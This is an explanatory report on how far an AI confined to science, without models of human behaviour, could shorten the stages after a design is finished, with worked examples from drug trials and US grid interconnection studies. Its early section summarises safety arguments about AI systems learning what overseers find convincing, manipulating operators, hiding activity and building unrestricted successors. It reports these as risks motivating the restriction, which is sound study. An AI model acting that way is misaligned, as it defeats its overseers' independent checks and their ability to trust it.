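# Which later stages of bringing a technology into use could a science-only AI speed up?

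## What a science-only AI is, and what remains to be done after a design is finished

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI for the two main decisions in its design. One system chose the protein to target, TNIK, and another generated the molecule that blocks it. The early discovery work took 18 months and involved 78 test molecules, according to *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, a report by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Reaching a molecule ready for human testing took under two years in total, compared with the usual four to five.

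Insilico finished that design years ago. In February 2023 the molecule already had orphan-drug status in the United States, a designation for treatments of rare diseases, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, but it is still not on the market. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken a dose in the Phase III trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and follow treatment over 52 weeks, according to its *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects final approval three to four years after the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions". Approval would then come in 2029 or 2030, more than six years after the molecule existed, and the time from the start of Phase III to approval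 would be at least twice as long as the early discovery work took.

Conditions may not be favourable. The earlier Phase IIa trial covered 71 patients and measured them at 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity (the air a person can blow out after a full breath), while those on placebo lost 20.3. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and nobody can tell from the molecule's structure whether the gain will last a year. If an AI had done the discovery work in an afternoon, approval would come perhaps a year and a half sooner, and patients would still be waiting for it today.

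In this report, the later stages are everything between a finished design and its effect in the world, and the time-to-impact is the calendar time from the finished design to its first substantial use. Insilico is already trying to shorten this time with AI, using a prediction platform called inClinico to forecast and improve the results of its trials. The main question here is how much of the later stages an AI could speed up if its builders confined it to science, engineering and mathematics and kept it from modelling how people think, choose or react. A second question is how much an AI without that restriction would add.

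### Why anyone would keep an AI ignorant of people

The restriction comes from AI safety research and goes back at least to a broader concern about what AI systems know. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed controlling what superhuman problem-solvers know so that people could use them safely without being able to read their inner workings. First, a capable AI would build the most compact system that can still learn. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how briefly something can be written down.) Making the system compact removes facts such as vocabulary, which take up space, so the empty learner can't guess whether to expect Chinese or Klingon. Next, copies of the learner would be taught from a curriculum that people had audited, a step Drexler calls knowledge metering. Finally, each copy would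 be returned to its starting state after every task, so that it couldn't accumulate information from the tasks. The result might be a system that is brilliant at designing hypersonic aircraft but knows no language or politics.

Drexler recognized that somebody still has to talk to the customer, and his appendix sketches a two-part engineering system that addresses this. The interface is a chat-and-sketch program that has information about the user's language and preferences. With a second program's help, it turns the user's wishes into a formal, essentially physical specification. The core programs that generate, simulate and score designs receive only this specification, so knowledge of people stays in the interface. He did not claim that this settles the matter. Safe parts can combine into a risky whole, and it can be very hard to judge how much a system might infer from a sample of everyday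 knowledge.

Four years later, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, identified knowledge of people as the part to leave out. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) applies the term "human model" to anything a system learns from what people say they want, what they do or what they approve of, and to broader attempts to imitate human thinking. A working test is whether a representation lets the system predict people's beliefs, choices or reactions, which a simulation of a liver does not.

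Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking an AI's designs. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city. Its owners test it on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and each time it produces a sensible-looking plan with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the owners should build the transit system depends on what information the AI has. If it only has information about technical matters such as tunnels and signalling, a plan that looks good probably is good, because a bad plan rarely looks good by accident. If it also has information about what planners find convincing, a plan could easily look good without being good.

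Bayes' rule, with invented numbers, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half of all candidate plans are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved plan is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. If the designer learns what reviewers like, so that they approve 80 per cent of its bad plans, that probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their judgement is no longer independent of the plans they judge. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit, and compare the designer to a pupil who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject.

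Leaving people out of what the AI knows only partly protects the audit. When reviewers reject a flawed plan and engineers repair the system and try again, the process favours whichever version gets past the reviewers, even if no version knows that reviewers exist. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than that of the system's own search, because it acts once per repair rather than at every step. That seems right for a few rounds, but it is less reassuring when a regulator sends the same dossier back many times.

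The other big reason to avoid human models is that they make manipulation easier. To hide its activity from its operators or talk them into something, a system has to predict what they will overlook and how they will respond, and a good psychological model helps with both. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore worry that a bug could turn a system with accurate human models into one that manipulates people. Their toy example is a programmer who gets a sign wrong, so that the system pursues the opposite of its goal. That mistake would be less harmful if the goal was solving puzzles than if it was satisfying human wishes. They also raise more speculative worries, including that a very detailed model of a person might have experiences that matter morally.

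Garrabrant later made a stronger version of the point about manipulation, based on what an inspector could distinguish by looking inside the machine. He thinks that with twenty years of real effort, people might learn to tell a superintelligent system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. But he sees no hope of telling whether a system is modeling its overseers for legitimate reasons or in order to manipulate them. If he is right, people could enforce a rule against thinking about people, but not one that only prohibits manipulating them.

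Hubinger (2020) named the idea "STEM AI" and described how to build it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a neural network computes) to make sure it reasons about nothing beyond those problems. He expects that the best such systems, if pushed to the limit, would probably develop aims that conflict with ours. A model that stays within its permitted subjects could also build another model that does not. STEM AI would be the only one of his eleven proposals that could not help with AI safety research, because making an AI serve people requires thinking about people.

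Hubinger thought that confining an AI to science could massively limit its usefulness. But he also thought that work on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other kind of advanced AI, and might help to cure major illnesses. A newly designed drug must still go through all the stages that rentosertib has ahead of it before it becomes a cure, so how much of these gains arrives, and when, depends on those later stages.

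### What the restriction costs

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thinks a science-only AI gives up too much, partly because it would be less useful. He considers how many yes-or-no answers it would take to pick out the behaviour users want from all the ways an AI could behave. Each answer is one bit and halves the possibilities, so ten bits narrow a thousand candidates to about one, and a capable system has vastly more than a thousand ways to behave. But bits about what people want, taken together, are an understanding of people. In his view, an AI without them can only become so useful, and somebody will build the more useful system unless the science-only AI's developers are far ahead of everyone else or the world has agreed not to build AIs that understand people.

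Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this. They could not say how to turn a vague human wish into an exact specification without modelling humans, and they saw no obvious way to use an excellent theorem prover to improve the world.

Shah also objects that the restriction hinders oversight. People can train an AI on results alone, for example by checking whether a bridge it designed stands up in a simulator. They can also grade its reasoning, which helps them notice when it reaches a right answer in a worrying way. But those grades contain information about the graders, which the system will learn. Shah guessed, with a number he admitted to making up, that feedback on reasoning would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add something like one per cent to a sales system, which already has plenty of it. If developers withhold that feedback, the system has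 to find its own way of reasoning through something like an evolutionary search, and its overseers may not be able to follow the result.

He also expects the protection to fade as systems improve. He grants that a somewhat superhuman physics system that knows nothing about people probably poses little risk of the worst kinds of trickery. But a vastly superhuman one with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about people, and could do so quickly.

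Garrabrant did not dispute most of this, but replied that the dangers differ in kind, because unsupervised reasoning may turn out alien while supervised reasoning learns about its supervisors. Since he has no plan that he thinks likely to work, he wants people to keep both routes open and put some effort into the neglected one. He sees a moderate chance that a physics system is significantly easier to make safe, and a small but not negligible chance that such systems would be enough to get the world through safely. He does not want the restriction to last forever. Shah thinks the supervised route is more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. The two disagree about how far anyone can trust human oversight of a very capable machine, and neither has evidence that would change the other's mind much. They agree that it is worth pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales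 and marketing.

The argument about usefulness is the one that bears on time-to-impact, and it applies to some tasks more than others. When someone has already written down the requirement, such as keeping a transformer below a certain temperature, the system has the information it needs and doesn't have to model anyone. When the task is to find out what a town will accept, nearly all the missing information is about people. How much the restriction matters therefore depends on which tasks take up the time.

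### Three readings of the restriction

The answer also depends on how literally one takes the ban, since the proposals can be read in at least three ways.

On the strict reading, the system never sees any data about humans, including their bodies. The purer forms of Drexler's metered specialists, such as theorem provers and systems that design computer chips, fit this reading. So does the wording of Hubinger's definition, which specifies abstract problems and a sandbox. This is the cleanest version, but it rules out most of medicine. For example, the system could not see any lung measurements from the rentosertib trial. This version may also be unattainable because, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, even an abstract puzzle carries a little information about whoever set it.

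The biology reading lets the system learn how human bodies work, including organs, doses and survival times, but not how people think or behave. Kumar and Garrabrant's definition permits this, because it concerns preferences, thinking and behaviour. Hubinger's examples seem to require it, because showing that a treatment cures an illness takes data on patients. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, easily fits this reading. Shah offered it as proof that an AI can do some science without modelling people.

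Under the use-only reading, developers train a general model on everything, and its users ask it only scientific questions. None of the proposals above would count this as avoiding human models. Today's general language models satisfy only this reading, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of text that people wrote, much of it about people. Such a model has learned what a convincing safety report looks like, whether or not anybody asks it to use that knowledge. The independent-audit argument and the argument from distance to manipulation therefore do not cover it.

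The biology reading is the sensible default, and "science-only AI" means that from here on. The strict reading would settle the question for drugs by definition, and the use-only reading would abandon the reasons for having a restriction at all. Even under the biology reading, a system that reads clinical records will learn something about human behaviour, because patients forget their pills and drop out of trials, and doctors' notes record moods along with blood counts. Builders who wanted to limit this would probably supply the measurements and withhold the notes.

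The choice of default also affects what counts as evidence. When a general language model does a piece of engineering work well, that is good evidence that AI can do such work. Inferring that a system without any knowledge of people could also do it is fairly safe when the answer follows from physics, but shaky otherwise.

### The later stages

Once a design is finished, someone has to test it, in patients for a drug or on prototypes for a machine. Before a power plant can connect to the grid, engineers must work out whether the network can carry its output. Local authorities and neighbours may have to agree to a site. Regulators examine the evidence and decide whether to license the product. The manufacturer has to learn to make it repeatedly to the same standard, at a cost that someone will bear. Then doctors, utilities or customers have to choose it. Some of this work is calculation, some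 is reaching agreement, and much of it is waiting. For example, analysis cannot shorten the 52 weeks that follow a patient's first dose in the rentosertib trial.

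## How to sort a task: technical, human-facing, waiting or mixed

Some technical tasks involve long waits that a science-only AI could not shorten, so it is too coarse to divide the later stages into technical tasks, which it could do, and human-facing tasks, which it could not. Cancer testing of drugs is an example. Regulators generally want animal cancer studies for any drug that people will take for six months or longer, and the usual set includes a two-year study in rats, according to *Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals*. The rat study uses 500 to 700 animals, as Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues (2024) note in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments*. The work is entirely technical, since the results don't depend on what anyone wants, but even an AI that could interpret them in a second would have to wait two years for the study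 to finish.

Sorting tasks into four classes works better than dividing them only into technical and human-facing. A technical task has a right answer that depends on physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics, and someone can check that answer without asking what anyone wants. A human-facing task is finished only when particular people agree, decide or consent. A physical wait is the time taken by a process that analysis cannot speed up, such as the ageing of a rat. A mixed task has a technical core but also needs a fact about people's behaviour or ends in someone's decision.

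### Six questions

To place a piece of work in one of these classes, ask the following questions in order.

1. What is the single output? Break the stage up until each task produces one thing, such as a number, a drawing, a signature or a finished part.
2. What does the right answer depend on: nature, or what people want or will do?
3. Whose agreement, if anyone's, ends the task?
4. What is the clock waiting for: analysis, a physical process, a queue or a person?
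5. Can someone check the output without trusting whoever made it?
6. Does the task lie on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets the finishing date?

The first step is to split the stage into tasks, because a single stage can contain many kinds of work. *Increasing operational and scientific efficiency in clinical trials* cites a 2006 analysis of 13 Phase III cancer trials in which going from the first concept to an open trial took more than 370 distinct processes and a median of 784 days. No single class could fit all of those processes. It also helps to note which tasks need another task's output. *Optimizing the study planning phase in an investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trial* points out that a vague draft of the trial plan can hold up the regulatory submissions, the contracts and the preparation of hospitals.

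What a task's answer depends on is separate from who has to accept it. Whether a crane's hook can hold ten tonnes depends on the steel, but the crane cannot start work until an inspector signs. If the inspector only checks the arithmetic, the signature mostly adds waiting time. But if the inspector has to judge whether a risk is worth taking, the task is mixed because it ends in a real decision.

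Queues fall into different classes depending on what would clear them. An AI that runs calculations can clear a queue of dossiers waiting for an engineer to run a calculation, but not one waiting for a committee to meet. At one hospital, preparing to start a trial took 24.8 weeks, and *Streamlining and cycle time reduction of the startup phase of clinical trials* lists pending approvals, too few staff and irregular ethics board meetings among the causes. Central ethics review in the United States often takes one to two months, followed by another month for the local board, according to *Diverse Recruitment for Clinical Trials Using Three Diversity-Enhancing Interventions*. In many trials, several changes were submitted at once to save on fees, which slowed each change further.

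The question about checking matters because the AI is kept ignorant of people so that reviewers can judge its work independently. A second engineer can check a proposed bolt size by running the equations in different software. Nobody can check a ten-year forecast of electricity demand until the ten years have passed, so whoever uses the forecast has to decide how far to trust it. That decision makes the task mixed, even if producing the forecast took only arithmetic.

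### Removing a wait instead of hurrying it

Analysis can sometimes make a two-year rat study unnecessary, though it cannot make the study run faster. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes testing guidelines for drug companies and regulators, now lets a company argue that the study would add nothing, using evidence such as what the drug's target does in the body, whether the drug disturbs hormones, and what six months of dosing did to rats.

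*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 45 compounds. Companies wrote their predictions before they knew the results of the two-year studies, and regulators judged the predictions independently. The companies thought the two-year study was unnecessary for 31 compounds. At least one regulator agreed on 24 of these, and all the regulators agreed on 12, or 27 per cent of all 45.

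One of the predictions failed badly. The company and the regulators expected a heart drug to cause no tumours, but rats developed cancer of the uterus at about twice the exposure planned for patients. The six-month study had already found heavier uteruses, which Bourcier and colleagues now treat as a possible warning.

Running the rat study is therefore a physical wait, while deciding to skip it is a mixed task. A science-only AI could assemble the biological case for skipping it, but ICH tells the company to consult the regulator first, which a company that runs the study doesn't have to do. Saving the two years therefore adds a human-facing task, and Vahle and colleagues expect companies and regulators to be cautious about it in the early years.

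### Ten times faster, same finishing day

Even if an AI could do a task in an afternoon, the project may finish no sooner, because projects run many tasks at once. In an invented example, an engineer spends 20 weeks on a site study for a small wind farm, then a builder spends 15 weeks on the foundations. A factory starts building the transformer at the same time as the study and takes 60 weeks. When the foundations and the transformer are both ready, a crew spends 5 weeks connecting and testing everything. The foundations are ready in week 35 and the transformer in week 60, so the farm starts up in week 65, even if an AI does the site study in an afternoon.

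Suppose an AI does the site study in 2 weeks. The foundations are ready in week 17 instead of week 35, but the farm still starts up in week 65 because the critical path runs through the transformer, not the study. The study already had 25 weeks of slack, meaning it could have finished 25 weeks late without delaying the start-up.

The same faster study would save time in a different project. If the factory could not start until the study had settled the transformer's size, the schedule would fall from 85 weeks to 67, saving the full 18 weeks. If the factory could start at once and needed only 30 weeks, the faster study would move the farm's start-up from week 40 to week 35. The same improvement can therefore save no time, 5 weeks or 18 weeks, depending on the tasks around it.

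Martinez, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Activating clinical trials*, found this pattern in the office that opens industry-sponsored trials at the University of South Florida. The 78 trials they timed took an average of 76.6 days from the arrival of the trial plan to permission to enrol patients. Contract talks averaged 54.9 days and budget talks 46.3. The two ran in parallel, and both had to finish before the trial could move on. In a computer simulation of the office with twice the usual number of trials, tripling the capacity for either contract or budget talks alone did not help. At the usual workload, doubling both capacities cut the simulated total from 82 days to 59.3.

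Contract talks took longer than budget talks on average, but their median was shorter, at 33 days compared with 40. A few very long contract negotiations pull the average up, so which of the two sets the date probably varies from trial to trial.

The simulation also separates working time from waiting time, when nobody is acting on a task. Each trial spent 40.1 days idle between steps. Doubling the capacity for both sets of talks removed 28 idle days but shortened the whole process by only 23, presumably because papers finished first spent some of those idle days waiting for the others. Queues also grow faster than the workload. When the number of new trials rose from 14 a month to 16, the queue for contract talks grew by 41 per cent and the total time by 11 per cent. An AI that only sped up drug discovery could therefore slow offices like this one by increasing the number of trials they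 have to handle.

### Splitting a mixed task

The simplest way to give a mixed task the exact specification that Kumar and Garrabrant call for is for people to supply the behavioural part as a number and let the AI do the rest.

"12 per cent of patients will drop out" is a small prediction about people, but it doesn't include why they leave or what would make them stay, so it is of little use for manipulating anyone. A table of dropout rates by age, income, mood and the wording of reminder letters would give better forecasts, but it would also be nearly a human model. The restriction therefore reduces accuracy, by an amount that varies greatly from task to task.

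Dropout is one of the easier cases to plan for. If a trial needs N patients at the end and a fraction d will leave, it has to enrol N/(1 − d). By the standard formula in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a trial needs 63 people in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Planners can estimate d from past trials. Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 388 publicly funded British trials and found that the median trial had usable results from 88 per cent of its patients. A trial that expects to lose 12 per cent would therefore enrol 144 patients to end with 126. If 20 per cent leave instead, about 115 remain, and the chance of detecting the difference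 falls only to about 76 per cent.

Planners often misjudge the dropout rate. *Feasibility of surgical randomised controlled trials with a placebo arm* found that planners allowed for a median dropout of 10 per cent, while the actual median was 4 per cent and individual trials ranged from 0 to 50. Borrowing the figure from similar trials helps. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Estimating the Expected Dropout Rates* (Cramer, Haller and colleagues, 2016) pooled 168 yoga trials and found a rate of 11.4 per cent in the yoga groups, while *Digital tools for the recruitment and retention of participants* gives an average of 30 per cent for trials in Alzheimer's disease. Some participants don't choose to leave. *Clinical trials in palliative care* reports that an average of 22 per cent of patients left such trials, mainly because of their symptoms or because their condition worsened. A science-only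 AI that is allowed to study bodies could predict much of this involuntary dropout itself.

Enrolling extra patients does not correct a trial's result if the patients who leave one group are mostly those getting worse. Suppose 100 people take a useless drug and another 100 take a placebo, and 30 in each group get worse. If 20 of the 30 in the drug group quit, only 10 of the remaining 80 are worse, or 12.5 per cent, against 30 per cent on placebo, so the drug appears to work. A science-only AI could test for this without knowing why anyone left, by assuming that everyone who quit got worse and recalculating the benefit. In this example, both groups would then be at 30 per cent and the apparent benefit would disappear.

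A science-only AI would be less accurate at choosing trial sites. It can work out which hospitals have the right scanners and enough patients with the disease, and how long blood samples would take to reach a laboratory. It cannot know whether the doctors will be keen or the patients willing, so each hospital has to supply a recruitment rate. Jacques and colleagues found a median of 0.95 patients per centre per month, with the middle half of trials ranging from 0.42 to 2.60. If 40 centres had to find 320 patients, the number planned for rentosertib, recruitment would take about eight months at the median rate, nineteen at the low end of that range and three at the high end. A hospital's own recruitment record should narrow this range, though people are not very good at forecasting recruitment either. Only 63 per cent of the trials reached their final recruitment target, and in a survey that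 Jacques and colleagues cite, 62 of 69 trial statisticians did not use statistical models to predict recruitment.

For electricity demand, people can give the AI several scenarios instead of one number. A town might have 50,000 cars and a substation with 25 megawatts to spare. Planners tell the AI that a fifth of the cars will be electric, that each will draw 7 kilowatts, and that 30 per cent of these electric cars will charge at the busiest hour. They would need 21 megawatts, which is within the substation's spare capacity. If a cheap night rate leads 60 per cent of owners to charge at once, they would need 42 megawatts, which is too much. The AI cannot predict which will happen, but it can calculate that the substation has enough capacity until about 36 per cent charge at once. The planners then only have to judge whether the true figure will be above or below 36 per cent, which is much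 easier than forecasting it exactly.

A supplied number works best when the AI's own choices don't change it, but in control room design they do. The AI can simulate the plant and find that a failed pump leaves 12 minutes before something overheats. Specialists in human performance can tell it to allow operators 10 minutes to notice and respond, and it can then automate every response that has to come sooner. But the 10 minutes assume an ordinary layout. If the AI puts two similar gauges side by side and operators confuse them, the real figure might be 30. Only trials with real operators would reveal that, so the design has to go back and forth between the AI and operators in a simulator. The dropout figure has a milder form of this weakness, because an AI that adds clinic visits to get cleaner data will probably drive away more patients than the planners allowed for.

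A drug label has the same difficulty and also ends in a negotiation. The AI can calculate the best dose for each body weight and level of kidney function. Without reading tests, it might choose five weight bands over two because five give more accurate doses. Suppose tests then show that 10 per cent of patients pick the wrong band when there are five, but only 2 per cent do when there are two. The AI can then compute which label does less harm. It cannot write a clearer sentence and know that it is clearer, so people have to write the versions and test them, and the company then has to agree the final wording with the regulator.

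### Nineteen tasks sorted

The table leaves out the critical path, because the same task can be on it in one project and off it in the next.

| Task | What the clock waits for | What people supply or decide | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy** | | | |
| Calculate currents and voltages after a new plant connects | Analysis | The plant's size and location | Technical |
| Size the cooling system of a battery | Analysis | The temperature limit | Technical |
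| Forecast peak demand ten years ahead | Analysis | Scenarios for cars, heating and charging times | Mixed |
| Lay out a control room | Analysis, then trials with operators | Response times and trial results | Mixed |
| Build a large transformer | The factory | The order | Physical wait |
| Measure a year of wind at a site | The weather | Nothing | Physical wait |
| Agree a lease with a landowner | The landowner | The terms | Human-facing |
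| **Medicine** | | | |
| Calculate how fast the body clears a drug | Analysis | Blood measurements | Technical |
| Set the size of a trial | Analysis | Dropout rate and smallest worthwhile benefit | Mixed |
| Choose trial sites | Analysis, then replies from hospitals | Recruitment rates and willingness | Mixed |
| Write a drug label | Reading tests, then the regulator | Wording, test results and approval | Mixed |
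| Decide whether to skip the two-year rat study | Analysis, then the regulator | The regulator's view | Mixed |
| Run the two-year rat study | The rats | Nothing | Physical wait |
| Follow a patient for 52 weeks | The disease and the drug | Continued consent | Physical wait |
| Agree a hospital's trial contract | The negotiators | The terms | Human-facing |
| **Engineering** | | | |
| Calculate where a bracket will crack | Analysis | The expected load | Technical |
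| Check that a cutting tool can reach every surface of a part | Analysis | The drawing | Technical |
| Run a bearing for 5,000 hours | The test rig | Nothing | Physical wait |
| Set a factory's noise limit at night | Officials and neighbours | The limit | Human-facing |

### Common sorting errors

Comparing the hours worked on a task with the days elapsed shows how much of it is waiting. If a scientist works 40 hours on a task that takes two years to finish, most of it is waiting, whatever the department does. The easiest mistake is to sort by subject instead, which puts a whole department's work in one class because toxicology sounds technical or public hearings sound human-facing.

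The opposite mistake is to call a task human-facing just because an official signs off at the end. If past records show that the official approved every correct calculation and rejected only wrong ones, the signature is a check on technical work. If two correct submissions got different answers, the official was using judgment beyond checking that the work was correct.

Assumptions about people are harder to spot when they are part of technical inputs. If the same equipment were moved to another country with the same climate, the strength of a cable would stay the same, but the evening peak in demand would move to a different hour because people there eat and go to bed at different times. An answer that changes when only the people change needs a behavioural input, which someone should supply openly.

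People also count time savings that don't bring the finishing date forward. When Martinez and colleagues simulated steadier contract and budget talks, the time that one finished set of papers spent waiting for the other fell from 14.2 days to 10.8, but the total time did not improve. Savings that add up to more than the change in the finishing date are a sign of this mistake.

Finally, a sorter can mistakenly keep using a number that people supplied before the design changed. The forecasts then miss in the same direction every time. For example, each new version of a trial might add visits and lose more patients than planned. The remedy is to ask people for a new number after every redesign, which means the time they take to reply counts toward the task's duration again.

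## Grid interconnection studies

Before a new power plant in the United States can connect to the grid, engineers must check whether the existing lines and equipment can handle it. Developers apply to the organization that runs the regional grid and join a waiting list called the interconnection queue. The queue held 2,061 gigawatts of proposed power plants and batteries in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's latest count, which the American Public Power Association reported in July 2026. The country's existing plants totaled about 1,320 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to *Queued Up* by Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025). Most of the study work is physics, and one grid operator has already automated part of it, so there is some evidence of how faster technical work affects the finishing date.

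### From application to agreement

MISO, which runs the grid in 15 central US states and Manitoba, Canada, studies new projects in groups it calls cycles. Its engineers explained the method at a June 2026 meeting held by the US Department of Energy (DOE), and the slides appear in DOE's *i2X Studies, Tools, and Interconnection Consistency and Harmonization* (2026).

The engineers start with a base case, a computer model of the grid as they expect it to be in five years. They add the projects that applied earlier, including those without a signed agreement, and the upgrades those projects are due to pay for. Then they switch on the new cycle's projects in the model and turn down existing plants so that supply still equals demand. The model therefore treats all the earlier projects as if they will be built, although that depends on what their developers decide.

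The next step is the power flow study, which shows how much power each line carries and the voltage at each substation. Electricity flows along every available route, and more of it flows along routes with less impedance (opposition to alternating current). Suppose a plant at A sends 150 megawatts to a city at B, over a direct line and over a detour through C made of two identical lines. The detour has twice the impedance of the direct line, so it carries 50 megawatts while the direct line carries 100. If every line can carry 120 megawatts, none overloads. But engineers must also check what happens when any single piece of equipment fails. If the direct line fails, all 150 megawatts flow through C and overload both lines there.

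In a simplified version of the calculation, the flow on a line is (θ₁ − θ₂)/x, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends and x is its reactance, the main part of its impedance. A voltage angle measures how far the alternating voltage runs ahead of a common reference. These equations are linear, so a computer can test thousands of failures quickly. The full equations also give voltages and losses, but they are nonlinear, so the computer has to solve them by repeated approximation, which sometimes fails to reach a solution.

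The short-circuit study calculates the surge of current that flows when, for example, a wire falls to the ground. A new plant adds to that surge. If a circuit breaker can interrupt 40,000 amperes and the plant raises the surge from 38,000 to 41,000, the breaker needs replacing. At MISO, the utility that owns the transmission lines does this calculation.

Stability studies simulate the seconds after a fault. Engineers check that generators stay in step with one another, that voltages recover and that the frequency does not swing too far. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through fast-acting electronics, and some of these projects need a finer simulation called an electromagnetic transient study. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, does these studies only for selected projects in weak parts of the grid, according to its *Cycle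 Schedule Update* (2026).

When a study finds a problem, MISO proposes a network upgrade such as a heavier wire or a new transformer, often together with the transmission owner. Developers can propose alternatives, and MISO says it accepts those that meet its entry rules and solve the problem, according to ESIG's *Questions i2X STITCH Regional Meetings MISO and ERCOT* (2026). Engineers then add the upgrade to the model and rerun it, because fixing one line can push power onto another.

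MISO splits the cost of relieving an overloaded line among the projects responsible, in proportion to the most megawatts each adds to the line in any of the tested conditions. If three projects add at most 50, 30 and 20 megawatts and the upgrade costs $40 million, they pay $20 million, $12 million and $8 million.

The transmission owner then carries out a facilities study, which sets out the cost and construction time of the equipment in more detail. Finally, the parties negotiate an interconnection agreement, the contract that sets who pays for what and how the plant may operate. MISO repeats and refines the system studies over three phases. In *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*, Westphal (2025), a manager at MISO, listed planned lengths of about 100, 105 and 60 days for the phases, followed by 108 days for the agreement. The planned total is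 about 373 days, but in practice cycles have taken three to four years.

### What MISO automated

Pearl Street Technologies, a company in Pittsburgh, makes a program called SUGAR that MISO uses for Phase 1. SUGAR builds the models, runs the power flow, chooses upgrades by MISO's published rules, divides their cost and checks that they work. It uses simplified equations to find likely overloads and the full equations to verify them. Pearl Street drew on methods for simulating computer chips. None of this requires a model of people. Apart from the electricity demand in its input files, SUGAR would satisfy even the strict reading of the restriction.

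MISO tested the program by having it repeat Phase 1 of the 2021 cycle. The results matched the earlier analysis 99.2 per cent of the time, according to ESIG's *Speeding up Interconnection Studies* (2025), a set of answers from MISO and Pearl Street. The original study took about 600 days from its official start to its final results, and Westphal said the program reduced the time from months to days.

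The 600 days were calendar time and presumably included collecting data, correcting it and waiting for replies, most of which is already done when a finished study is repeated. The match rate covers the problems found on the grid, not the cost of fixing them. If the studies differed on 8 problems in 1,000, one of the 8 could still require a $100 million line. The test also compares the program with MISO's older software rather than with the behaviour of the real grid.

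Live studies are a better guide. MISO started the 2022 cycle in March 2023 and finished its Phase 1 in July 2025, after SUGAR resolved problems that had stalled it indefinitely. Phase 1 of the 2023 cycle took about 90 days. For the 2025 cycle it took 54 business days (about eleven weeks), according to RTO Insider's *MISO* (2026), a trade-press account of a board meeting. That is much less than the more than two years for the 2022 cycle, but far more than the single day that Pearl Street's David Bromberg had forecast in pv magazine's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024).

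The improvement is limited to Phase 1. In April 2025 MISO had no plans to use SUGAR in Phases 2 and 3, and Pearl Street did not automate stability or electromagnetic transient studies. On MISO's planned schedule, completing Phase 1 instantly would save 100 of the 373 days, which is less time than it takes to negotiate the agreement.

Some customers also distrust the results. Beth Soholt of the Clean Grid Alliance, which promotes renewable energy in the Midwest, told MISO that developers were having trouble reproducing them. MISO says anyone can reproduce them with its published models and any standard power flow software. The disagreement matters because developers use the Phase 1 costs to decide whether to continue and put down money. A speaker from the energy company Engie said at the June 2026 meeting that the new tools were fast but still had to get better at identifying realistic upgrades.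 More analysis could probably solve the reproducibility problem, since a second engineer with the same inputs should get the same flows.

### PJM's tool reads applications

PJM's AI project concerns an earlier and smaller task. Tapestry, a Google offshoot, developed a tool called HyperQ that reviews application documents and points staff to the parts to check. In April, PJM (2026) said it expected the tool to reduce study times. By August, PJM had accepted 715 of 811 applications, according to T&D World's *PJM Fast Tracks 700 Energy Projects Into First Reformed Grid Review*. But PJM was still planning to evaluate the tool's impact, according to its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026).

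Until PJM publishes that evaluation, the time savings are only what a developer and its customer hope for. PJM allows 91 days for reviewing applications, so a tool that speeds up the review could save at most about three months. A science-only AI could do only part of the review. It could check an application's electrical data, but not the proof of finance and of the right to use the land, which are questions of law and business.

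### Why the queues stayed slow

For agreements signed in 2025, the median time from application to signing was well over three years, according to Berkeley Lab's 2026 figures. The median time to commercial operation was more than five years in the regions with data. Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) reviewed the seven regional grid operators in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* and found no strong evidence yet that interconnection had become faster. They work for the consultancies Grid Strategies and Brattle, and wrote the report for Advanced Energy United, an industry association that wants quicker connections. This gave them a reason to judge the operators harshly, but Berkeley Lab's figures are consistent with their finding.

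These figures would look poor even if automation worked very well, because any improvement will take several more years to appear in them. An agreement signed in 2025 after a three-year wait began as an application in about 2022, and MISO finished its first Phase 1 with SUGAR only in July 2025.

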